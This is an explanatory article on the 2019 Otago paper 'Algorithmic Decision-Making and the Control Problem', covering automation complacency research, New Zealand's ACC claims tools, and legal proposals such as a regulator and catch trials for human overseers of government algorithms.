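# Otago researchers on human oversight of algorithmic decisions and automation complacency

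## Why would a more reliable algorithm make its human overseer worse?

"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" is about what happens to people who supervise a computer that is usually right. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan published it in the journal *Minds and Machines* in December 2019. By then public agencies had begun to use machine learning, software that extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, to help decide matters such as who gets parole and which calls to a child-welfare hotline need following up. A common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person takes part in the decision or must approve it. Zerilli and his colleagues argue that this safeguard tends to weaken as the software improves, because people stop checking a system that rarely gives them reason to. They base this on decades of human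 factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, rather than on an experiment of their own. Most of that research concerns pilots, drivers and plant operators, not judges or caseworkers.

All four worked at the University of Otago in New Zealand. The staff page of their joint project, *Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand*, lists Gavaghan in law, Knott in computer science, and Maclaurin and Zerilli in philosophy. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable trust that supports legal research, funded the three-year project with a $400,000 grant. When the university announced the project, Gavaghan, who led the team, was already worried about overtrust. He said AI technologies have "a veneer of objectivity" because people think machines cannot be biased.

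The Otago researchers use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of a human supervisor to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when overseeing a reliable automated system. Writers on AI safety often use the same phrase for the difficulty of keeping a superintelligent machine under human control. In human factors research, automation complacency means ceasing to monitor a system actively because one assumes that it works. A claims officer who approves a batch of files unopened is complacent. Automation bias means following a system's output while ignoring, or not seeking, contrary information. An officer shows this bias by opening a file, seeing a document that contradicts the computer's score and going with the score anyway. The researchers take a real case close to automation bias from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software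 helps caseworkers judge calls to the child-welfare hotline, and Eubanks describes caseworkers who felt tempted to move their own estimates of risk towards the model's.

### From the cockpit to the control room

The Otago researchers trace the idea to two papers on aviation, one by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in 1979 and one by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry in 1980. The 1979 paper supports the idea less strongly than its place in the history suggests. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel 1977), an earlier technical report of the same work, describes five students in basic flight training who either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The handling of the system occasionally changed abruptly, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed. Students who were steering noticed sooner but were slightly less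 accurate. Of two previous studies, one had found that passive monitors took two to five times as long to detect a change, and the other that monitors did better than people at the controls. Wickens and Kessel attributed the advantage of steering to the feel of the control stick, which gives information that a monitor lacks, and not to trust in the autopilot.

Wiener and Curry (1980) brought reliability into the discussion in *Flight-Deck Automation*. They reasoned that crews with very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become good at handling them, while very reliable equipment leaves crews little to detect. Equipment of intermediate reliability might be "quite insidious", since it seems highly reliable and the operator may be unable to cope when it fails. This is close to the 2019 argument, but Wiener and Curry offered it only as a plausible answer to an open research question,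 and supported it mostly with testimony and accident reports. For example, an airline's training manager had written that good first officers, after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, displayed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to the older Boeing 707 to train for command. The airline doubled their en-route training time.

The best-known statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which amounts to watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not. Her chief irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Yet this arrangement deprives operators of the practice and current knowledge of the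 plant they need to make that contribution.

### Four difficulties

Building on Bainbridge, the Otago researchers distinguish four difficulties in monitoring. One, the capacity problem, is that the supervisor often cannot follow what the machine is doing. A computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so the person can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge asked by what standard the human should accept or reject the computer's decisions if the plant's owners installed it because human judgement was not good enough. She called this "an impossible task". The researchers take an example from Baxter and colleagues' *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012). In high-frequency trading, the system may execute many more trades while a human is still diagnosing a fault, and some of those trades may exploit the fault.

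The attentional problem is that people cannot watch a display for long when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, put the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Plant managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A modern example is the driver of a car that steers and brakes itself but still requires someone to watch the road. Such drivers are less able to anticipate a request to take over, and when one comes they must go instantly from almost no work to a great deal.

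In the attitudinal problem, the supervisor could check the system and understand what it is doing, but has come to believe there is no need. Wiener and Curry describe an accident of this kind. One clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. While the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet, the captain and first officer removed the bulb fitting and had trouble reassembling it. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral until it hit the ground. Nobody in the cockpit noticed the loss of height, although the instruments showed it and an altitude alert had sounded.

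The last of the four, the currency problem, is that skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, and will have to take over just when the process is behaving oddly and calls for more skill than usual. Airline trainers told Wiener and Curry that they could see the loss in pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment, and many crew members regularly switched the autopilot off to stay in practice. At the time, no accident investigation had named lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

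Most of the 2019 paper concerns attitude. This is partly custom, since human factors researchers had concentrated on it in the years after Bainbridge, who gave it only a few remarks. The Otago researchers also think that the four difficulties worsen one another, so a remedy for one may ease the others. For instance, a supervisor who cannot follow the machine's reasoning will be more inclined to overrate its output. Attitude is also the most direct link between the machine's quality and the supervisor's conduct, and their thesis depends on that link.

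### The argument and the experiments behind it

When a system performs well, its supervisor has reason to trust it. Checking then seems like wasted effort, especially when other work is waiting, so the supervisor checks less and can miss the occasional failure. The danger is greatest with systems that are good enough to win trust but still make errors worth catching. People stay alert when a tool is obviously poor, and there is almost nothing to miss when a tool hardly ever errs. The Otago researchers call this near-perfect level "better than human" and base their recommendations on it.

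Much of the later research on whether people check reliable automation less builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation, tracking a target with a joystick and managing fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The program corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to spot each one it missed and press a key. For one group, the program's reliability was constant: it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

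People in the alternating group soon detected more than 80% of the program's misses. The constant group's detection rate stayed low, and the difference was statistically significant in every block after the first. For the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group then improved but did not catch up.

This is good evidence that steady automation makes people worse monitors, but not that *more reliable* automation does. Within the constant group, people with the 87.5% program and people with the 56.25% program performed about the same, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The program's unchanging reliability lulled participants. An algorithm in an office probably also has much the same error rate from month to month, so the finding still bears on the Otago argument, though for a slightly different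 reason than the Otago researchers give. The instructions also matter. Participants were told that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, and the warning did not keep the constant group alert. But they were also told to focus on the tracking and the fuel, which is close to asking them to neglect the gauges.

The effect depended on people having other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants in all. With three tasks to do, people using automation of constant reliability became markedly worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. A caseworker with a full in-tray is plainly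 in the first situation, while an official who only reviews the algorithm's output might be in the second, at least for half an hour.

These programs failed several times an hour, far more often than a good decision tool would. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each participant only one failure to find. More people found it when it came in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last 10. This held for a simple monitoring task and for a complex one performed alongside other work, but people who had only the complex monitoring task did equally well early and late. A busy monitor is therefore liable to miss even one rare failure, which is what the Otago researchers fear. They also claim that detection improves as reliability falls, relying on a 2004 study by Bagheri and Jamieson. Its results point that way,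 whereas those of 1992 had shown no difference.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research to that date and concluded that experience and training do not reliably protect people. Complacency appears in experts as well as novices, and extended practice does not remove it. Explicit briefings about the risk do not weaken automation bias either. The review suggested that training people to divide their attention might help, since complacency arises mainly when they have several tasks at once, but the Otago researchers knew of no study that had confirmed this.

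Parasuraman and Manzey differ from the Otago authors over what complacency is. Their review, subtitled "an attentional integration", holds that operators with limited attention give it to their manual tasks and neglect the automated one. The Otago authors reply that this neglect is a symptom, because operators let other tasks distract them only when they believe the system can run unsupervised, and they watch an unreliable system more closely. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the claim that a system's reliability determines how vigilant its operators are, and experimental results on that conflict. If limited attention is the underlying cause, a lighter workload might help more than any change to the machine.

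It is also uncertain how far results about gauges apply to decisions about people. A participant in the simulator had seconds to act and saw the pointer jump back to the centre after a correct response. A parole judge has a file, more time and hardly any feedback. If the tool rates a prisoner as dangerous and the judge keeps him in prison, nobody learns whether the tool was right. Judges can therefore hardly come to trust such a tool by watching it succeed. They may trust it because of its reputation instead, in which case they could trust even a poor tool. The paper mentions a system in Washington, D.C., that went into use in 2004 and ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group that had examined the system, attributed this to a long-held assumption that someone had rigorously validated it.

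### A worked example

Even if people check less as a tool improves, the overall result may not get worse, because there are also fewer errors to catch. It depends on how steeply the checking declines. In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 cases to decide, and an official working without software gets 200 of them wrong. The agency can buy a tool that is right 90%, 97% or 99.5% of the time, with the official supervising it.

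| Arrangement | Errors the tool makes | Share the official catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | – | – | 200 |
| 90% reliable tool | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 97% reliable tool | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| 99.5% reliable tool | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 97% reliable tool, more careful official | 300 | 50% | 150 |

The first four rows reproduce the pattern that the Otago researchers describe. The official stays alert when using the crude tool, and together they halve the errors. The better tool makes the official less vigilant, and the agency ends up worse off than it would be with no tool. The best tool needs no checking.

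In the last row only the catch rate has changed, from 20% to 50%, and the official using the 97% tool now leaves fewer errors than the official working alone. The number of errors left is N × (1 − r) × (1 − c), where N is the number of cases, r the reliability of the tool and c the share of its errors that the official catches. With the 97% tool, the official has to catch more than a third of the errors to do better than working alone, and more than two thirds to do better than with the 90% tool. If c stayed the same whatever the tool, as it roughly did between the two constant programs in the 1992 experiment, a more reliable tool would always leave fewer errors. The argument therefore holds only if checking falls steeply somewhere between mediocre and excellent tools, and the experiments available in 2019 did not measure how steeply it falls for decisions like these.

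The table also leaves out correct outputs that the official wrongly overrides. The 90% tool gets 9,000 cases right. A suspicious official who reverses only 2% of those adds 180 errors to the 100 the official misses, for a total of 280, which is more than in any row of the table. The 1992 experiment could hardly have measured such errors, since the response keys did not work while the program was correcting a fault.

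## When does the paper allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions, and how should the work be shared?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, treat complacency as a fixed feature of people, so they ask how to design around the control problem rather than cure it. As a general rule, they say, people should use an algorithm for a high-stakes or safety-critical decision only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Once a tool is that good, they argue, a supervisor who approves everything it produces does little harm.

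They see three ways to avoid the problem. An agency can use a tool so plainly imperfect that people stay alert, automate only parts of a decision, or wait to use a tool until it outperforms people. It can also combine these, for instance by automating one part of a decision with a tool that outperforms people at that part.

The authors accept that deliberately choosing a poor tool needs justifying, and they argue that such a tool may still draw on information that people lack. Software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend finds patterns in databases no judge could read, and it does not suffer from decision fatigue. The judge and the software work on the same question by different means, much as an expert witness assists a judge at sentencing. The authors still urge great caution, since some of these tools, such as the American program COMPAS, are notorious for bias. They also concede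 that as the tools improve, complacency will gradually return without people noticing.

This concession is serious because an agency would have to notice when its tool had become good enough to make complacency a danger, and the authors give no figure for that point. The option also assumes that people watch poor tools more closely, but the experimental evidence for that is mixed.

### Near perfect or better than human?

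The authors use "near perfect" and "better than human" for a single threshold, but in one of their own examples, software outperformed human experts and was still far from perfect. It predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. The authors describe case prediction software as arguably approaching the threshold, and their summary table recommends using it with no human in the loop.

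The two standards give different reasons for not worrying about complacency. A near-perfect tool makes almost no errors for a supervisor to catch. With the court software, a supervisor who approves everything leaves 25 errors in every 100 cases, compared with the experts' 40, but someone who could recognise a few of the 25 would do better still. The experts probably could not. If they overrode the software every time they disagreed with it, accuracy would fall back to 60%. So the lower standard can justify preferring the machine to the person, but the quality of checking still matters. Predicting how judges will rule also doesn't show how they ought to rule.

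Whether an algorithm outperforms people can also depend on the mix of cases. The authors note in a footnote that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can produce more false alarms than true detections. They think this does not affect their argument as long as the machine outperforms people, but the condition's rarity can also determine whether it does. In an invented example, software identifies 90% of dangerous prisoners and correctly clears 80% of harmless ones, while a judge identifies 60% and clears 95%. If half the prisoners are dangerous, the software is right 85% of the time and the judge 77.5%. If only 1% are dangerous, the software is right about 80% of the time and the judge about 95%. An agency therefore has to run the comparison on its own cases and decide which kind of error it considers worse.

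### Splitting a decision

The authors represent a decision as D, made up of smaller decisions d0, d1, d2 and d3. In one of their examples, border control, whether to admit a traveller depends on smaller decisions such as customs clearance, drug detection and passport verification. Automated gates already check passports, while officers and sniffer dogs do much of the rest.

Let d3 be the passport check. If the gate is better than human, officers can ignore d3 and concentrate on the other parts. If it is plainly imperfect, they must work on d3 as well, using the gate's result as help. The arrangement to avoid is a gate that is nearly always right, with an officer watching in case it is wrong. The authors' summary table marks that arrangement "Danger! Control problem!" Rearranged, the table reads:

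| Arrangement | Human role in the automated part | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly imperfect tool, whole decision | Works on it with the tool's help | Medical diagnostic tools | Proceed with caution |
| Plainly imperfect tool, one part | Works on it with the tool's help | Tools that predict reoffending | Proceed with caution |
| Mostly reliable tool, one part | Monitors the tool | Car that steers and brakes while the driver watches | Danger |
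| Better-than-human tool, one part | None | New Zealand accident claims tool | Recommended |
| Better-than-human tool, whole decision | None | Fully self-driving cars (eventually), case prediction software | Recommended |

Splitting a decision therefore does not by itself prevent complacency. The researchers argue that complacency gets worse when people have several tasks and trust the automated one, so an officer with other real work will not necessarily stay more alert than one who only monitors. They accept that a system's size makes some difference. Drivers tend to overestimate large, complex systems, but their trust in small ones, such as automatic transmission or basic cruise control, is probably deserved.

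It is not always clear which row of the table a tool belongs in. The table treats medical diagnostic tools as plainly imperfect, but elsewhere the authors say that diagnostic software is arguably approaching the better-than-human standard. A tool moving between those two conditions passes through the dangerous one. The authors also treat the passport example inconsistently. They first suggest that a less-than-reliable system might safely replace the officer who checks passports, but later say that a human using an imperfect tool must also attend to d3. Only the later statement fits their general rule.

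The researchers favour dynamic/complementary allocation of function (DCAF), which splits a decision between human and machine by what each does better and lets them hand over work where both are competent. The machine must be near perfect at its parts of the decision, or someone will have to monitor it. Cutting the decision into smaller pieces makes it easier to find tools that good. It should also give the person absorbing work and a steady workload, so that they don't jump suddenly from idleness to an emergency.

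Six principles are meant to guide the design. The first, division of labour, calls for clearly separating the human's tasks from the computer's. Complementarity determines how to divide them, with people keeping to what they do best, such as communication, empathy and conceptual thinking, if the decision needs those skills. The authors conclude that the human should be "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", and in many cases perhaps should not even know what they are.

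The argument for barring the decision-maker is that human adjustments tend to introduce errors. But the authors also cite evidence that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its results. A harder problem is that someone still has to find out when the machine goes wrong. The authors quote Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a failure cannot be obvious to people who never see the output, so barring the decision-maker makes sense only if somebody else audits the machine.

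Dynamism means handing work back and forth between person and machine, as when a driver switches off cruise control and takes over the accelerator, and it helps people keep their skills. The authors warn that hand-over is dangerous unless human and machine are nearly equally proficient, with the machine perhaps marginally better. Yet their general rule lets a machine replace a person only if it is *significantly* better. Cruise control can satisfy both conditions because driver and machine are each almost perfect at holding a steady speed. On a task that people often get wrong, a machine that met the general rule would be too far ahead of people to hand the work back safely, so people would lose the skill.

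The other principles are looser. Co-evolution means that designers should let users adapt a tool as their needs change, and pragmatism means that new tools should fit existing practice, even if that practice looks archaic. Context-sensitivity means that each agency can weigh the principles differently, which is sensible but makes them hard to violate. For example, the authors' model case has no hand-over, and they count this as context-sensitivity.

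### Accident claims in New Zealand

The model case is a claims tool at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs New Zealand's compulsory no-fault scheme for personal injury. ACC processes about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to handle every claim to some degree. The new tool, built with data from 12 million past claims, immediately accepts straightforward claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and sends the rest to staff.

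Zerilli and colleagues describe three checkpoints. The system first checks that the claim contains all the essential information. It then looks for words that place the accident in a known category, such as "fall" or "rugby accident". At the last checkpoint, a statistical model estimates the probability that the claim should be accepted, and the system accepts claims that score above a threshold. A second model scores the remaining claims for complexity, and the system accepts those that are simple enough. A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to a member of staff. The system cannot decline a claim. Zerilli and colleagues consider this ingenious because it turns a potentially high-stakes decision into a very low-stakes one.

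A technical summary by ACC (2018) differs on some details. The accident category does not affect approval, although certain words in the description, such as "yawn", count against automatic acceptance. Only claims that narrowly miss the first threshold go to the complexity model, and ACC accepts the simple ones because they cost too little to be worth further consideration. So the safeguard for these claims is partly the low cost of a mistake, which is a different standard from requiring the algorithm to be more accurate than humans.

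It is unclear whether the tool is better than a human. The Otago researchers say people could not do the tool's part of the work as accurately or as quickly, but they cite no comparison. According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, the tool's score is the probability that a person assessing the claim would accept it. A tool built to reproduce staff decisions can be faster and more consistent than staff, but agreeing with them does not show that it is more accurate. It might still improve on a person's first impression, because ACC trained it on the latest decision in each case, made after any new information had arrived.

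ACC tested the tool before launch on claims from late 2016. When set to accept 90% of eligible diagnoses, it accepted 115,558, of which ACC later declined 409, mostly because of information received after registration. The tool's accuracy was therefore 99.65%, compared with about 96% if every diagnosis had been accepted. Accuracy was lower for the last diagnoses accepted. ACC later declined about 0.15% of the safest 70% of diagnoses, but about 1.1% of those added by going from 70% to 90%, roughly seven times the rate.

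ACC later made that change. The tool went into use in September 2018, over a year before the Otago paper appeared, but the paper assesses it from the plans. ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022) includes two internal reviews of the tool's performance. At first the tool accepted 70% of non-specialist claims, and the rest put considerable pressure on the staff who assessed them. ACC lowered the probability threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, when the acceptance rate reached 90%. It raised the target to 95% during the 2020 lockdown, when its offices were shut, lowered it to 93% afterwards, and then returned it to 95% "to support new ways of working". The December 2020 review advised against lowering the threshold any further. A low error rate made these changes acceptable, but workload prompted several of them. The Otago rule covers a tool's reliability when an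 agency adopts it and barely addresses this kind of pressure afterwards.

Staff check about 650 automatically accepted claims a week. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found only seven that ACC should not have accepted. In most of these, the accident described could not have caused the injury, which the tool had no means of detecting. Seven is a minimum, because people are bad at spotting errors this rare (about one in 5,300 claims), and an error was counted only if the checker became suspicious and an assessor then declined the claim.

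According to its *Injury claim statistics*, ACC accepted 2,103,485 claims in 2025, 65% of them within a minute. The acceptance rate was 99%, but that figure excludes held and duplicate claims, so the rise from 96% may not be due to the tool.

ACC now also has a tool, HICO, that looks for claims to stop paying. Bradley reported in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (2026) that HICO uses a large language model to search the records of people on weekly compensation for minor injuries such as sprains. The trial began in October 2025 and the full roll-out in June 2026. HICO flags claims that may no longer qualify, and a case manager reviews each one and can refer it to a clinical adviser. Advisers recommended suspension for 23.5% of the claims found with HICO, compared with about 15% of those staff had found by hand. HICO may select claims well, or a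 flag may make people more willing to suspend them, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which. ACC listed over-reliance by staff among the risks.

In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), an ACC executive said that people still make all the decisions and that half of the roughly 2,100 flagged claims led to no change. In the other half, staff increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but he could not say how often they did each. By the Otago authors' reasoning, so many flags that lead to no change should keep case managers alert, and a more accurate HICO would be riskier to supervise. But HICO's purpose is to find candidates for an adverse decision, so it lacks the feature they admired most in the earlier tool. HICO can account for little of the recent surge in suspension letters. ACC sent 17,310 letters in 2021 and 68,147 between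 January and October 2026. HICO's flags amount to about 3% of the 2026 figure, and the number of letters had already doubled in 2025, before the roll-out. ACC says that it now sends the letters for more purposes.

### Keeping supervisors alert

Many agencies will keep using mostly reliable tools with a human monitor, whatever the rule. Zerilli and colleagues consider several ways of keeping that monitor attentive, including accountability. They cite a 2000 study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The Otago researchers infer that random checks and audits might help, but add that the effect on complacency is a separate question from the effect on bias, and that Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the result conclusive. Audits also require a known right answer.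 ACC can often establish one for an accident claim, but a parole board cannot do so for a prisoner it does not release.

The authors find particular promise in catch trials, which are errors planted to test whether the supervisor is paying attention. They regard catch trials as a version of the imperfect-tool option because planting errors makes a reliable system less reliable "by stealth". The agency can remove planted errors before they affect anyone, which it can't do with the unknown errors of a truly poor tool. The agency could also use catch trials to measure attention. If ACC mixed 20 unacceptable claims into its weekly checks and staff found only ten, it would know that the official error count was probably too low. The authors warn that caseworkers might come to assume that any odd-looking case is a plant, and they want more research before anyone issues guidelines.

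The Otago researchers expect little benefit from adding a second human as a safeguard. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and similar effects occur when two operators monitor the same automation. The researchers are no more hopeful about training, because practice and briefings have had poor results.

They are less certain about asking officials to form their own judgement before they consult the algorithm. This might reduce both complacency and bias, but in their view it comes close to telling people not to use the algorithm. That objection seems too strong, because an official who has already reached a view can still use the score to find cases that deserve a second look. The routine also keeps officials practised at making their own judgements. Its main drawback is the time it takes to work through every file in full, since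 agencies often buy these tools to save that work. It also doesn't stop an official from dropping a sound judgement on seeing a different score.

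## What legal remedies have the authors proposed?

The December 2019 paper contains little law. The Otago researchers made their legal case seven months earlier in *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, a project report on the government's use of predictive software. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue there that an official who trusts an algorithm too much may be acting unlawfully as well as carelessly. They also propose a regulator, because they doubt that the people affected can hold agencies to account on their own.

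### Improper delegation and fettered discretion

When Parliament gives a minister or official the power to make a decision, that person has to make it. Improper delegation is the unlawful transfer of that power to someone or something not authorised to hold it. An immigration department might do this by hiring a private company to decide refugee claims. An official can also do it less visibly, by signing off other people's advice without reaching an independent view. Fettering discretion means unlawfully failing to exercise judgement, for instance by applying a departmental policy to every case without considering exceptions.

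Automation bias could lead an official to fetter their discretion or to delegate it. Gavaghan and colleagues quote the legal scholar Marion Oswald, who suggests that staff who rely unthinkingly on their own agency's algorithm may be fettering their discretion, while those who rely on an outside company's may be delegating it. In an invented example, a statute lets a housing official grant emergency accommodation to anyone in serious need, and a program scores each application. An official who reads the file and considers the score before refusing has made a decision, but one who refuses everyone scoring below 40 has turned the score into a rule. Under that rule, an applicant with a low score and an unusual reason for needing a room gets no real decision from the official named in the statute.

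Officials may lawfully use software as an aid, since they have always been free to seek advice. But the Otago researchers expect complacency to reach the point of rubber-stamping, and they think this danger grows as tools become more reliable. The experiments conflict on whether reliability has this effect, but the legal argument does not depend on it. A court asks whether the official exercised judgement, and an official can fail to do so with a mediocre tool as well as a good one.

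### What legislation can settle

Parliament can remove the problem of delegation by authorising computer programs to make decisions. For example, section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, which Zerilli and colleagues reproduced in slides for a lawyers' conference in May 2019, allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, "under the Minister's control", to make decisions that the minister "may, or must" make under designated migration law. The wording covers discretionary powers as well as duties, and the subsection on the slides sets no standard of accuracy. Gavaghan and colleagues advise agencies to seek such authority only for tools that are better than humans at the task, and they doubt that algorithms will meet that standard where a decision calls for real discretion.

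The authors' design advice makes statutory authority for automation more important. DCAF leaves some parts of a decision wholly to the machine and bars the official from interfering with the results. Suppose a statute allows a border officer to admit a traveller if the officer is satisfied of the traveller's identity. If an automated gate checks the passport and the officer may neither see nor override the result, the officer has not been satisfied of the traveller's identity. The design prevents complacency by taking the task away from the official, which public law forbids unless Parliament has agreed to it.

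In 2019 the researchers thought New Zealand agencies could get approval through general delegation provisions in existing statutes, such as the Crown Entities Act 2004. Knott, who worked on the 2019 document, takes a stricter view with Bocacao and Lensen in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (2026). They say that where a statute requires a specified person to act, a system's action counts as that person's only if legislation explicitly provides for it.

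Bocacao and colleagues report that such provisions in New Zealand usually require the system to work "with reasonable reliability" and a person to be available at all times to do the job instead. They also let people act in the system's place if it is clearly wrong. Reasonable reliability is a lower standard than outperforming a human, and somebody has to see the output to be able to step in. An agency could satisfy both the statute and the design advice by withholding the gate's results from the front-line officer and giving a separate reviewer the power to correct them.

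Some agencies need no such provision. The law gives most of ACC's administrative decisions to "the Corporation" rather than to a named officer. Bocacao, who works at ACC, and colleagues therefore see a need for special authority only if ACC wants to automate decisions reserved for qualified assessors, such as what rehabilitation support someone needs.

Legislation can authorise a program to exercise a discretion, but it can't turn the program's rules into judgement. If Parliament created the discretion because it could not foresee every case, the unforeseen cases remain a problem.

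### Proving automation bias in court

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) consider how UK courts might respond to automation bias. They suggest that an official who relies only on a score may have fettered their discretion, ignored a relevant consideration, or breached the duty to find out enough about the facts. When they wrote, no court had applied these principles to automation bias. They are more cautious than the Otago researchers about how common the bias is among officials, and warn against assuming it wherever a person works with an automated system.

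A challenge would be straightforward if, for example, an official overlooked a medical report. The applicant could point to the report, and the court would not need to ask whether a computer caused the oversight. A claim that depends on automation bias would be much harder to prove. The bias develops gradually and officials rarely admit to it, so the best evidence would probably be a pattern in the agency's data, such as adverse decisions in every case that the software flagged as high risk. Governments may not collect such data in enough detail, or publish it.

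Even good data on how often officials agree with a tool would be ambiguous. Officials who agree with an accurate tool 98% of the time may be rubber-stamping its output, or they may have checked every case and found little to change. These are harder to tell apart when the tool is more accurate, so litigation is likely to be least effective with the reliable tools that worry the Otago researchers most. Catch trials, which test whether officials notice deliberately planted errors, would give better evidence.

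### The promise of a human

Many policies try to protect people by promising them a human decision-maker. Gavaghan and colleagues warn that this promise can be a "regulatory placebo" that reassures people without making them safer. They argue that a rule may be worse than no rule if a nominal human presence is enough to satisfy it.

The Otago researchers discuss Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Even where an exception applies, people may still be entitled to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The word "solely" weakens the article if adding an official who approves everything is enough to avoid it. People also can't use a right to human review if they don't know that a computer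 decided their case. The researchers therefore say that any general right to human involvement should come with a right to know about the automation.

Remedies can also be difficult to obtain. In a 2010 case, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of information from a debt collector to a credit reporter breached the Privacy Act's accuracy principle, in effect requiring a human in the loop. But the complainant could not show that the breach had harmed her, and when no human was involved in a decision, the person affected will often struggle to show what difference one would have made.

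The researchers think human judgement is useful because people can notice a decisive fact that a tool doesn't account for, although they are worse at arithmetic. Two rulings by New Zealand's Court of Appeal illustrate this. In *Belcher*, a case about supervising an offender after release, the court observed that an accident leaving him tetraplegic would undermine the prediction of reoffending, whatever his score. In *Peta*, a person had miscalculated a risk score, and the court directed that only electronically scored results be used as evidence in future.

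In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried a different safeguard, allowing judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing only if they also received a list of warnings about the program. Gavaghan and colleagues thought this was worth exploring but wanted research on whether it worked. Their caution was reasonable, since general briefings have a poor record. A warning that the specific tool is often wrong might work better, because it gives the judge a reason to distrust the score.

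### A regulator and a public register

Gavaghan and colleagues argue that individual rights are not enough, because people often lack the knowledge or money to challenge a decision, and a single case may not reveal how a tool treats a whole group. They propose an independent regulator, preferably with the power to demand answers and refuse permission, but leave its exact form open.

An agency that wanted to use a new tool, or an existing tool for a new purpose, would first assess it internally. It would then send the regulator a report covering privacy, human rights and transparency, with a rating of the tool's accuracy. The regulator could accept the proposal, ask for more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse. New uses would need review because a harmless tool can become harmful in another setting. The researchers give the example of using a screening tool for young offenders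 to assign them to boot camps.

After approval, the regulator would enter the tool in a register, and the agency would report on it every one to three years. The public would get an annual account of the tools in use, including their input and output variables unless disclosure would help people game them. The researchers also want independent, public oversight of the tools' accuracy. To make algorithms open to public inspection, they propose that agencies build them in-house or buy them on terms that allow inspection.

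The researchers want continuing monitoring to cover human control, but do not explain how to measure it. An accuracy rating for the tool alone would miss much of the control problem, because if a person is supposed to catch the tool's errors, the regulator also needs to know how many they catch. Agencies could report the results of catch trials next to the accuracy figures.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because human oversight appears to provide protection. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned human oversight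 works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The Otago researchers agree with Green that human oversight can give false reassurance, but they are more willing to let a machine work alone once it clearly outperforms people.

### A checklist for buyers

Zerilli later returned to the legal problem in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for public officials that was part of a research programme supported by the UK's culture department. The three researchers first reviewed existing reviews about AI in government, narrowing 514 records to 35 systematic reviews. They also looked for legal concerns about due process in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada, covering policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in each country.

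They found few publications on automated public administration that dealt with automation bias, their main subject, and it had not become a major issue of procedural fairness in any of the countries. Some reports, particularly Australian ones, had mentioned it briefly. The guide anticipated more litigation. Its leading example of failed automation is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which averaged people's incomes to calculate welfare debts that they often did not owe. The courts found the scheme illegal. But the method of calculation was wrong, so Robodebt is better evidence of the harm from bad automation than of officials trusting good automation too much.

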